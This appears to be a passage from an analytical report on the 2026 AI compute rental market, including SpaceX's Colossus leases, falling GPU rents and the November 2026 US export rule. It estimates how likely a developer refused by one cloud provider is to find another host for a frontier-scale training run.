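According to the prospectus SpaceX filed in May, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity came online. The agreements cover Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, and either side may end them on 90 days' notice.

According to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*, Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said a week later that the deal was a 180-day lease, with a 90-day cancellation right for both sides after that, and that SpaceX had asked for the short term. The 180-day term does not appear in the filing.

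The two accounts fit together if May 2029 is the date on which the lease ends when nobody cancels it, and the 180 days are an initial period in which nobody can. The filing would then simply have left out the initial period. What differs is how long Anthropic could count on the chips:

- Under the filing's wording alone, SpaceX could have taken the site back after 90 days, and Anthropic's firm commitment was at most $3.75 billion.
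- Under Musk's version, with the 180 days counted from the announcement, the earliest possible end was January 31, 2027. That is about nine months, or roughly $11 billion.
- If neither side cancels, Anthropic pays nearly $45 billion over three years.

Ninety days is just enough for a training run on the normal schedule if nothing goes wrong, while nine months covers even the longest run that makes economic sense. Musk told Anthropic that SpaceX "might need it back at some point" if computing became very scarce, but also promised a reasonable transition. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk also said SpaceX can reclaim the capacity if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, but that condition does not appear in the press release.

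SpaceX had already built Colossus 1, so it did not need a long contract to finance construction. A company that built a site for its own use may therefore be a better source of short leases than a neocloud, but it is more likely to want the site back.

Anthropic appears to have paid a premium for the speed. If the $1.25 billion had covered only the 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1, the price would be about $7.80 per GPU-hour. The chips at Colossus 2 lower that figure by an unknown amount. For an hourly price of $2.35 per H100e, the rate for a one-year H100 contract in March, SpaceX would have to have included about 450,000 H100e from Colossus 2, or four-fifths of what the site had in April. That seems unlikely, since SpaceX said in the same filing that it was training Grok 5 there.

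### Low efficiency and empty machines

Many articles about the lease say that xAI was using only 11 percent of its chips' capacity. The number comes from an internal memo that Business Insider reported first. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* explains, based on a person who saw the memo's data, that the number is model FLOPs utilization across about 500,000 GPUs. This is the same kind of ratio as the 40 percent of peak used above to calculate chip counts.

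A chip can be running a job all day and still show 11 percent utilization if it spends most of its time waiting for data. The Information also notes that training comes in bursts, with quiet periods while researchers study the results and decide what to do next. Depending on how xAI calculated the figure, it may cover both chips that were working slowly and chips that were idle. Axios likewise says it is unclear how much of the low figure came from weak demand and how much from inefficiency.

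Other developers achieve higher utilization, but none comes near 100 percent. A researcher at a rival told The Information that most of xAI's competitors find it hard to exceed 40 percent. Mujtaba's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* gives 43 to 46 percent for Meta and Google.

At 40 percent utilization, xAI could have done the same work with about 140,000 GPUs, leaving 360,000 for someone else. But it would first have had to fix its software, and a developer that manages this may prefer to use the freed chips to train a larger model. Utilization of 11 percent suggests that the owner was getting little from its chips, which makes an outside offer more attractive, but it doesn't show that the other 89 percent were available to rent.

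### SpaceX's later customers

Colossus 1 was the first of several large rentals. Within two weeks, Anthropic expanded its deal to take newer GB200 chips at Colossus 2 during June, and Musk said SpaceX was talking to other companies.

Google signed next, on June 5. According to measuredai's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, the contract covers about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs for $920 million a month, from October 2026 through June 2029. Google could withdraw if SpaceX had not delivered the chips by September 30, with a one-month grace period, and from the end of 2026 either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. The price is about $11.50 per GPU-hour, which suggests Blackwell chips. If so, the block equals about 275,000 H100e. Google waited just under four months for it.

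Under an April 19 agreement, Cursor gave SpaceX data and intellectual property instead of cash rent for capacity on Colossus 2, which it used for reinforcement learning. In June SpaceX announced that it would buy Cursor with its own shares, so this is a weak example of a newcomer finding a host.

Anthropic's rent to SpaceX has more than doubled since May. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (November 29, 2026), Anthropic was to pay $3.1 billion a month from December, once SpaceX had delivered all the contracted capacity. At $10 to $12 per GPU-hour, the extra $1.85 billion a month would pay for 210,000 to 250,000 Blackwell GPUs, or more than 500,000 H100e. SpaceX has supplied outsiders with at least two frontier-scale blocks in 2026 and probably more, though Anthropic's additional chips may not all be on one network.

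The end of the same lease could free the largest block yet. In early November, Anthropic executives told analysts that the lease would not continue past the middle of 2027. Musk replied that Anthropic had told him it would very likely keep renting and wanted to rent much more. Both companies may be negotiating in public. If Anthropic leaves, SpaceX will have to use all the capacity that the $3.1 billion a month pays for or rent it to others.

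### The surplus of late November 2026

In the last week of November, several sources reported that chips were becoming easier to find. SemiAnalysis told its clients in a November 24 note, quoted by Parekh, that it saw "signs of a broader pricing cooldown". Its data had still shown rents rising a few weeks earlier.

According to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, the note's main evidence came from SpaceX. SpaceX had cut the rent on small Blackwell clusters from about $15 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers pay. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX was offering to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 per GPU-hour.

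SpaceX资讯 (2026), in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, adds figures from Ornn's index of completed rentals. On November 23, the H200's rental price was 16 percent below its peak twelve days earlier, and the B200's was 8.8 percent below its November peak. The B300's price had fallen the most, by 24 percent since mid-October, to $10.87.

Liquid Compute, a New York start-up that is building an exchange for computing capacity, also recorded a fall, though from a much lower level. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, reports that the company's B300 rental price fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24. That was still far above the $4.55 recorded a year before.

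Ronit Jain, Liquid Compute's chief executive, linked the fall to new US licensing rules for data centers that serve Chinese customers. He said that neoclouds in the Asia-Pacific region that had been selling to Chinese companies had "excess capacity" and were trying to place it in the United States. He did not name any sellers or buyers or give quantities. His company earns money when capacity changes hands, so his account needs support from someone with less at stake.

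Only the H200 cluster has a published size.

| Capacity on offer | Number of chips | Likely block size | Location | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200s that Anthropic is giving up | About 50,000 | One cluster of up to 50,000 H100e | SpaceX, probably Colossus 1 | Early 2027 |
| Small Blackwell clusters at SpaceX | Not published | Probably up to 5,000 GPUs, or 12,500 H100e | SpaceX | November 2026 |
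| Chips meant for Chinese customers | Not published | Not published | Asia-Pacific | November 2026 |
| Chips that AI start-ups are subletting | Not published | Probably small | Not published | December 2026 |

The H200s are probably at Colossus 1 because, according to Bloomberg, SpaceX's newer sites use Blackwell chips almost exclusively. A cluster of 50,000 H200s can complete about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at 16-bit precision, enough to train a model one step behind the frontier. With 8-bit arithmetic, it could match the training compute of Grok 4 in under five months and that of GPT-6 Astra in a little under ten. At $5 per GPU-hour, renting the cluster for 90 days would cost $540 million.

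The fall in prices seems not to have reached the largest clusters. On November 28 Musk wrote that rents were falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer and rising, sometimes a lot, for large clusters with the fast links that training needs. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) points out that his remark covers tightly connected clusters, not every large order. Musk has an obvious interest in persuading large customers that prices are rising, and no public index tracks rents for such clusters to check his claim against. Still, one would expect small lots to come free first, since many customers hold them and large blocks are under long contracts.

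Any large block in Southeast Asia would most likely be at DayOne's Nusajaya campus, the only site in the region above 150,000 H100e in Epoch AI's table. Its users are unknown, so the campus can't be linked to the chips Jain described.

The surplus lasted at least into early December. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, published on November 30, describes a "sudden overhang of supply" in recent weeks. On December 3, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that brokers saw start-ups quietly looking for tenants. The price evidence is less clear, because on November 28 the implied rents for the H200 and B200 were above Ornn's figures from five days earlier, while the B300's had hardly changed. If the figures are comparable, part of the fall in rents had already reversed.

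Supply could loosen further in 2027. Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate that AI chip shipments will rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. But manufacturers were still behind on orders in late November. Stan reports delivery times of 26 to 40 weeks for new B300s and 14 to 26 weeks for GB300s, so a refused customer that bought its own chips could wait three to nine months before installing any.

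### Resold and cancelled contracts

Developers signed long contracts during the shortage because they feared having too few chips, and some now have more than they need. Faisal (2026), in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, summarizes what brokers told The Information about the small but growing market for reselling this capacity. One well-known start-up was reselling capacity even though it earned tens of millions of dollars a month from its AI business. The chips often stand idle between training runs.

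A gap between two training runs may last only a few weeks, however, before the first tenant wants its chips back. Few start-ups rent enough chips for a sublease to help a frontier developer. A subtenant also runs on the original provider's hardware, so a developer which that provider has refused can't get around the refusal by subleasing if the contract requires the provider's consent.

Cancelled plans can release much more capacity. According to Axios, OpenAI took capacity in 2024 that was originally intended for Musk. An AI developer that withdraws before a site is finished may leave the owner with tens of thousands of chips on order and debts to pay. The owner then needs another customer of similar size quickly, and would have good reason to consider a refused customer that can pay. But OpenAI and Anthropic are usually looking for capacity too, and owners and lenders already know them.

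### Neoclouds in financial trouble

Falling rents are dangerous for neoclouds that have borrowed heavily. CoreWeave and Nebius shares both fell 11 percent on November 24, the day of the SemiAnalysis note. None of the capacity that came onto the market in November is known to be from a bankrupt provider, but more failures would be likely if rents kept falling.

A neocloud's bankruptcy would release fewer chips than one might expect, because its customer contracts are often its most valuable asset and its creditors would want those customers to keep paying. The neocloud might change owners while its customers kept using the same clusters. A newcomer could hope for chips that were unsold before the bankruptcy, or for a half-built site whose owner had run out of money. Where Nvidia has guaranteed the rent, it might step in as the tenant, and the newcomer would then have to deal with Nvidia.

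The failure of a large customer would free more capacity. If an AI developer with a five-year contract stopped paying, the provider would have an installed, working cluster and no income from it. The provider could sign a new customer within weeks. A refused developer might also get its best terms then, unless a collapse in demand had caused the failure and left the refused developer short of money too.

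### New sites before their tenants move in

New construction adds far more capacity than departing tenants release, and it can be quick. SemiAnalysis reports that xAI acquired the warehouse for Colossus 2 on March 7, 2025, and by August 22 had installed about 200 megawatts of cooling, enough for some 110,000 GB200s. Comparable work by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took 15 months. If its host could build at xAI's speed, a refused customer would wait at least six months for a frontier-scale cluster, plus the time to get the chips running.

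Most builders already have a tenant when they start, or intend to use the site themselves. SpaceX is the main exception. It plans to have 2.5 to 3 gigawatts running by the end of 2026 and to add about 10 gigawatts in 2027. If this capacity matches Colossus 2 in computing capacity per megawatt, each gigawatt would provide almost 1.2 million H100e, enough for seven clusters of 150,000. Even if SpaceX completes only a small part of the plan, it could have large blocks to rent out or use for Grok.

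Outside Google's campuses, Epoch AI's table shows three other sites that have no named user and are due to add a large amount of capacity:

- QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa, which appears to be late in opening, is due to reach 3.5 million H100e in November 2027.
- Vantage TX1 in Texas is due to reach 150,000 H100e in August 2027.
- STACK NVA02 in Virginia is due to reach 250,000 H100e at the start of 2028.

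All three belong to landlords, and a landlord is unlikely to build on this scale without a tenant. Someone has probably reserved most of the space under an agreement that isn't public. Anyone looking for a host should still ask, because a site whose tenant is late or has changed its plans would first appear in public data as one of these blanks.

### How often a large enough block appears

Epoch AI's table of each site's capacity over time shows 16 increases of at least 150,000 H100e at a single site from June 2025 to May 2026, or about one every three weeks. Eleven were at sites where the table names a user other than Meta, and three were at Meta's own sites. Only the other two, at Google's Pryor campus and at Nusajaya, may have lacked an obvious user, and Google needs many chips itself.

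Lowering the minimum size to 30,000 H100e gives between 40 and 50 increases, depending on whether a site's first entry counts. Seven were at CoreWeave, Microsoft or Oracle sites with no named user. Those sites are the most plausible places for a new customer to have found space, but nobody outside the companies knows whether any had room.

Blocks that owners or tenants release add to these. The estimates in the last column combine the two sources and are guesses.

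| Block size | Increases in Epoch AI's table, June 2025 to May 2026 | Public cases of large blocks let or offered in 2026 | Blocks a newcomer might obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 H100e | 16 | Colossus 1 and Google's contract with SpaceX; probably Anthropic's additional chips | One to three a year |
| 30,000 H100e | 40 to 50, including the 16 above | The same, plus the 50,000 H200s | Perhaps three to six a year |
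| 10,000 H100e | Unknown, since the table omits most small sites | SpaceX's small clusters | Probably available at most times since November |

If blocks of 150,000 H100e came free at random one to three times a year, the chance of at least one appearing within six months would be roughly 40 to 80 percent. A refused customer's chance of getting one would be lower, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would also be bidding. The timing is also not random, since a fall in demand would release several blocks at once and a shortage could leave the market without any for a year.

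Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest site doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year. If releases of capacity grow at the same rate, blocks of 150,000 H100e will be about three times as common at the end of 2027. But the capacity that a frontier-scale run needs is growing up to 3.6-fold a year, so the supply of blocks large enough for the newest models would stay about the same or shrink slightly. A developer content to remain at the level of late 2026 would find a host more easily each year.

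Growth also makes older sites less important to their users. Colossus 1 became the world's largest AI data center in 2024, and SpaceX rented it out 20 months later, when Colossus 2 had twice its capacity. But a tenant that needs more chips can also keep its old ones. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, the next former record-holder in Epoch AI's data, took the record in June 2025, and Amazon has kept enlarging it for Anthropic.

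SpaceX is the seller in all the confirmed frontier-scale cases in the table. It entered the rental market in 2026 with weak demand for its own models, a share sale approaching and more sites under construction. No other owner is known to have been in that position. If SpaceX is the provider that refuses, or decides to keep its chips for Grok, there is no other public example of a block this size that a newcomer could have rented at short notice.

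## Whether a provider with room would accept the customer

Some providers with a free block of chips will still turn away a customer another provider has refused. The first provider's reason for refusing is the best guide to whether they will. A refusal for lack of chips gives other providers no reason to distrust the customer, but a legal ban usually applies to them too.

### Reasons for refusing

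| Reason for the first refusal | Would a second provider share it? | What could change the second provider's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No capacity | No, if it has a free block | Nothing needs to change |
| Poor credit | Usually | Prepayment, or a guarantor |
| Rivalry | Seldom | A high enough price |
| Breach of terms | Depends on the breach | Proof that the customer has fixed the problem |
| Legal risk | Nearly always, if the same law applies | A government licence |
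| Feared danger | Unknown | Perhaps outside tests of the developer's models |

A customer with poor credit has the same problem with every provider, because providers and lenders all look at the same financial accounts. Poor credit matters most when a neocloud still has to finance the site. An owner that has already paid for its chips can take a customer with weaker credit for a few months, especially one that pays in advance.

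A rivalry between one provider and a customer doesn't extend to other providers. Elon Musk has sued OpenAI, so SpaceX might be unwilling to host it, but Oracle would have no reason to care. Even direct competitors often do business with each other. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic even though its Gemini models compete with Claude.

How much a breach of terms matters to another provider depends on the breach. Any provider would worry about a customer that didn't pay its bills or attacked other systems from its rented machines. But if the customer broke a policy that only the first provider has or enforces, the second may not mind.

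Refusals based on fear of danger are the hardest to predict, since two providers can look at the same plan and disagree about the risk. A worried provider's answer may also depend partly on how many alternatives it thinks the customer has. Refusing would lose the provider income without stopping the training run if a competitor took the work, but it would prevent the run if no one else could host it.

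A provider that says it has no capacity may have another reason for refusing. That answer is a polite way to turn down almost anyone, and few people would question it in a year like 2026.

### What the second provider would know

A provider negotiating an order for 60,000 GPUs learns who is paying, how strong the customer's finances are, and what hardware the customer wants, but it does not automatically learn that another provider has refused the customer. The customer has little reason to mention the refusal, and the first provider probably owes the customer confidentiality. Providers have no known register of refused customers.

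Few companies can host a training run of this size, and they deal with many of the same brokers, lenders and chip suppliers. A second provider would probably hear through them that the developer was looking for a very large cluster, but might not hear why the previous host had refused.

The checks that American law requires mostly concern the customer's identity. Providers may not serve people or companies under US sanctions. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, but it had not finalized the rule when the administration changed a year later. An export rule from November 2026 gives providers a strong reason to find out where a customer and its ultimate parent company have their headquarters. None of these rules requires providers to assess whether the customer's model could be dangerous.

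Acceptable-use policies restrict what customers do with a service. Amazon's, for example, forbids illegal activity, breaking into other systems, sending spam, and encouraging violence or other serious harm. Training a large model normally involves none of these. A provider that refused a developer for fear of the resulting model would have to interpret a general clause about harm broadly to justify it under the policy.

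The wording matters much less before the provider signs a contract than after, because a provider can decline a new customer without giving a reason. Once it has signed, it needs grounds to end service, and a customer that loses its cluster halfway through a run may sue. The provider would also lose the remaining take-or-pay income.

### What competition law allows

American companies may generally choose their own customers, a principle the Supreme Court set out in *United States v. Colgate* in 1919. Agreeing with competitors to refuse a customer is riskier, because the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and such a boycott is a classic example.

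If providers agreed to refuse a developer, a safety motive may not protect them in court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would lead to unsafe structures. Training runs differ from construction, but providers could not count on a court deciding differently.

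Sharing information is not always illegal, but if three providers discuss a developer and then all refuse it, the discussion could become evidence that they agreed to refuse it. Congress dealt with a similar problem in banking through section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which under certain conditions protects banks from liability for sharing suspicions of money laundering. Cloud providers appear to have no comparable protection for warning each other about training runs.

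Companies can still reach the same decision separately. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler because of posts that encouraged violence, and Apple and Google removed its app from their stores. Parler sued Amazon, alleging a conspiracy with Twitter. The judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service and found little more than speculation behind the conspiracy claim. Parler came back online with a much smaller host about five weeks after Amazon cut it off, but a social network needs only ordinary servers, which thousands of companies can supply.

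The safest way for several providers to refuse the same dangerous run is probably for each to decide independently, using published evidence. This is slower than conferring with each other directly, and it works only if someone outside the developer has evidence to publish.

### Reasons to accept

Leaving a cluster empty is expensive. A block of 60,000 GB300s brings in about $170 million a month at July's six-year contract price, and would bring in $430 million to $520 million a month at SpaceX's November rates. A neocloud has to repay its loans even without a customer, and its chips lose value every month.

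A refused customer can also try to persuade a provider by offering to prepay or accept a shorter notice period. Neither helps if the law bars the provider from serving that customer, and a provider with a waiting list may get similar terms from a customer that nobody has refused.

### Pressure to refuse

Other companies can make a willing provider hesitate. An anchor tenant may have an option on the rest of the site, and a tenant such as OpenAI or Anthropic would have little reason to let a competitor use that space. Lenders can put conditions in their loans, and insurers could apply similar pressure because lenders usually want the buildings and equipment insured. However, no insurer is publicly known to have objected to a data center's tenant.

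Nvidia has unusual influence because most neoclouds depend on it for their next generation of chips. It has also helped match customers with providers. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reports that Oracle and OpenAI dropped an expansion at Abilene in March after long talks over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Nvidia then helped Meta in its talks with the developer, Crusoe, about leasing the site. Epoch AI later listed Microsoft as the owner of the chips at what appears to be the same expansion, so Nvidia's help probably did not decide who got the site.

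Nvidia can also limit which customers its partners serve. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that partner clouds faced a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers even before the US government acted. Google and Amazon are less exposed to such pressure because they have their own chips.

Reputation matters too, but less when the customer accounts for a large share of the provider's revenue. A provider can easily drop an embarrassing customer that accounts for 1 percent, but a frontier-scale customer might account for a quarter, and lenders could worry more about losing that customer than about keeping it.

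### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI needed more computing than Microsoft, its exclusive cloud provider since 2019, would supply. In June 2024 OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle announced that OpenAI would also use Oracle's data centers, as an extension of Microsoft's cloud. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive position for new capacity but kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the work before going elsewhere.

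Other hosts were eager to take OpenAI as a customer. CoreWeave announced a contract with it worth up to $11.9 billion in March 2025. Reuters reported in June that OpenAI had also agreed to rent from Google, one of its main competitors. In September The Wall Street Journal reported a contract with Oracle worth about $300 billion over roughly five years. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in October, when OpenAI committed to spend another $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

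The case is good evidence that a lack of capacity at one provider doesn't deter the next from accepting the customer, and that rivalry need not deter it either. It is little evidence of how providers would treat a customer that another has rejected as unsuitable. Microsoft remained an investor and a supplier throughout, and its agreement made the moves possible. A developer with an exclusive contract and a less cooperative host might have to go to court before it could sign with anyone else.

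### Anthropic and SpaceX

Musk called Anthropic "evil" in February 2026, but in early May his company SpaceX leased it all of Colossus 1, evidently because the rent mattered more than the quarrel.

A provider's public hostility is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse. It could still make the customer's position less secure, since either side can end the lease on 90 days' notice. But no host had publicly refused Anthropic over its conduct. Anthropic was just short of chips, and it could pay more than $1 billion a month. A smaller developer that Musk disliked might have been refused.

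### The Israeli military unit

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's cloud to store a huge number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Some Microsoft employees were already protesting against the company's work for the Israeli military. In September Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services, saying it did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

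Microsoft said it had reviewed its own business records without looking at the customer's content. Those records showed how much storage the Israeli defense ministry was using in the Netherlands and that the ministry was using AI services. A provider can evidently find enough in its business records to act on, at least when journalists have already told it what to look for.

The Guardian reported that the unit had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Dutch data center within days of the first article, before Microsoft acted. The newspaper's intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon. Amazon did not comment, and nobody has publicly confirmed where the data ended up.

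If the sources were right, a second hyperscaler, Amazon, was ready to take a customer whose alleged conduct had made front pages worldwide, so it must have known about the allegations. Amazon may also have had less freedom to refuse. In October 2025 the Guardian reported that the Israeli government's 2021 cloud contract with Google and Amazon bars them from suspending the government's access, even if it breaches their terms. A developer with enough bargaining power could ask for a similar clause before any dispute arises.

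Storage is much easier to move than a training run, because many providers can hold 8,000 terabytes and the unit did not need a block of connected accelerators. The case is useful for judging whether providers are willing to host such a customer, but it should not raise the estimate of how many have room.

### Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

Chinese developers are the largest group of refused customers. US export controls stopped them from buying the best Nvidia chips, so many rented the chips in other countries. This was generally lawful because the controls covered sending chips across a border but not using them remotely. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control office, decided in 2009 that cloud computing was not an export and confirmed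 this in 2014.

At least one leading model seems to have come from such a cluster. 龙 reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot had trained on GB300 chips in Thailand. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. By August, a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies rented chips abroad, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*.

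Nobody has published the total capacity they found. These are the most useful partial figures:

| Capacity | Size | Limits of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers in Johor, Malaysia | More than 2.3 gigawatts under contract, up from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 | Covers all customers, and contracted space may not be built |
| DayOne, a landlord in four Southeast Asian countries | About 2.3 gigawatts of bookings | ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the largest customer, but its share is not public |
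| Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud, at one Malaysian site | 68.4 megawatts | Ended in February 2026 |
| Megaspeed's Speedmatrix unit at DayOne | 18 megawatts | DayOne is ending the contract |

At roughly 1,000 H100e per megawatt, Megaspeed's larger site could have held almost 70,000 H100e and the smaller one about 18,000. Neither site was big enough for a training run at today's frontier on a normal schedule. Johor as a whole could hold several frontier-scale clusters if most of its contracted power went to AI chips, though its data centers also do ordinary cloud work.

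Delayed and cancelled contracts give another rough measure. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the new rule. That would pay for about 72,000 GPUs, or 180,000 H100e, if all of it were for five-year rentals of GB300s at $4.00 per GPU-hour. If the contracts were shorter, the same amount would rent more GPUs.

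### The rule of November 19, 2026

BIS (2026) said the new rule brings the treatment of remote access closer to the existing controls on shipping hardware. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

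Computing counts as significant if its total processing performance exceeds 12 million. This official measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That is about a thirteenth of a 10,000-H100e cluster and about a two-hundredth of a cluster large enough for a frontier training run today.

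A Chinese developer can't easily avoid the rule by splitting a run across data centers, because BIS adds together the capacity of sites that share resources and work as one system. Even if BIS counted each site separately, a run needing 150,000 H100e would have to use about 200 sites.

The rule also covers later changes of use, so a neocloud that imports chips for a Japanese customer can need a licence if it then gives a Chinese company access to more than the threshold. Providers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions".

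A refusal is likely to spread because a provider that accepts the customer could lose its future supply of chips. A data center that already has its chips might want to keep a good customer, but it will need new ones within a few years. American law can therefore influence a host in Malaysia that has no American owner, customer or lender, if that host wants to keep buying American technology.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. Companies with American headquarters can qualify for an exclusion. So an American developer may still find hosts in these countries, while local neoclouds have trouble expanding.

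### How suppliers, lenders and landlords reacted

Chinese companies expected the rule. A week before it took effect, The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that they were hurrying to reserve chips abroad.

Nvidia reacted more broadly than a ban on Chinese customers would require, so even a host willing to follow the rules could not be sure of getting chips. TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) summarizes Financial Times reporting that Dell and Supermicro had told buyers in the four countries that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. Nobody knew how long the stoppage would last, and one cloud executive complained that providers had no guidance on how to apply for a licence.

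Lenders became cautious too. Aolani, a cloud company in Singapore, had planned to supply ByteDance, but TechSpot reports that some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for the project. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) describes lenders delaying a loan extension for a company with a Malaysian data center and many Chinese clients.

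*US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Citigroup and JPMorgan added export-control terms to a proposed loan, which might reach $6.6 billion, for Bridge Data Centres, a landlord owned by the investment firm Bain Capital. A breach of those terms could allow the banks to declare a default. About a dozen bankers at Asian and European lenders said their firms had not changed their terms, so a landlord that found the American conditions too strict might be able to borrow elsewhere.

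In February 2026 Bridge told its lenders that it had replaced one tenant, Megaspeed, with another cloud company, Zenlayer. Megaspeed was under US investigation for allegedly smuggling Nvidia chips into China, which it denies. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* gives the size of the reassigned block as 68.4 megawatts. Bridge was also trying to double an existing loan to at least $5 billion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026), so it had a good reason to reassure its lenders.

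Nine months later, Megaspeed still had space at DayOne through Speedmatrix. Speedmatrix had also run Nvidia chips for Alibaba at another company's site in Johor, according to a New York Times report cited in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). Evidently, not every other landlord had followed Bridge's decision, although the investigation was public.

An official blacklist had a much stronger effect. On November 23 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and several of its units on the Entity List, which bars listed companies from buying advanced American technology without a licence. The next day Malaysia said it would advise data centers not to host, lease space to or serve the blacklisted companies. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) puts the number of blacklisted companies at seven.

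DayOne began contacting its lenders that same day. The Business Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed Malaysian unit following US chip curbs* (2026) reports that DayOne promised to end its relationship with Speedmatrix within 90 days. DayOne also wanted to revive a delayed US share sale, which could go ahead in 2027 only if the company cut all ties with Megaspeed, according to Faisal's *DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens* (2026).

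This tenant was easy to give up because its 18 megawatts made up less than 1 percent of DayOne's bookings, and by keeping it DayOne could have lost its loans, its share sale and its tenants' access to chips. ByteDance will be harder to give up because it is DayOne's biggest customer. It has its headquarters in China, but a provider serving it can still apply for a licence. What DayOne and its other tenants do by the February deadline will show more about how landlords treat a customer they depend on.

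Refusing one customer can also free capacity for another. In this case, Zenlayer took over Megaspeed's space at Bridge, and some Asian neoclouds that lost Chinese customers began looking for American ones. An American developer refused for unrelated reasons might find more hosts in the region because of the rule.

### No public refusal of a dangerous run

No provider is publicly known to have refused a frontier-scale run because it thought the run itself was dangerous. Microsoft objected to what the Israeli unit was doing with its services. The export rule depends mainly on where a developer and its parent are headquartered, and would apply equally to a harmless model. In the closest example, Musk claimed that SpaceX has the right to take back its chips if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, but SpaceX has not used that right.

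Some providers may have refused customers privately. A provider with doubts about a developer could say it had sold out, and neither side would gain much by telling the press. Public cases probably overrepresent customers that found another host, since a developer that fails to find one may quietly train a smaller model. The ease with which OpenAI and Anthropic found new hosts may therefore not be typical.

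Providers might react to a feared danger as companies did to the suspicions about Megaspeed. One could act first while others carry on, most of them changing course only when a government makes the risk official. This is a guess from a single episode involving landlords and smuggling. Danger from a training run would be harder to prove than that a name is on a blacklist, but it might also frighten a host's own staff and directors more.

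If a legal ban caused the refusal, a count of hosts by owner should exclude every host the law can reach, including foreign hosts that need American chips. If the provider refused over capacity or rivalry, the count should normally exclude only that provider. If it refused because it feared danger, the evidence does not support a single number, so the count should be a range. The high end excludes only the first provider, and the low end excludes every host that learns of the danger.

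## Worked estimates for three refused customers

A short formula turns the four questions into a rough probability. Let n be the number of owners with a large enough cluster. Let r be the chance that such an owner rents to outsiders, f the chance that it has a large enough block free in time, and w the chance that it accepts the customer. If owners act independently,

> chance of at least one host = 1 − (1 − r × f × w)^n

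The part in brackets is the chance that a given owner fails on at least one of the three, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that every owner fails. The expected number of hosts is n × r × f × w.

With the purely illustrative values n = 10, r = 0.7, f = 0.2 and w = 0.5, each owner has a 7 percent chance of being a host, and the customer has a 52 percent chance of finding at least one. If w falls to 0.1, the customer's chance falls to 13 percent.

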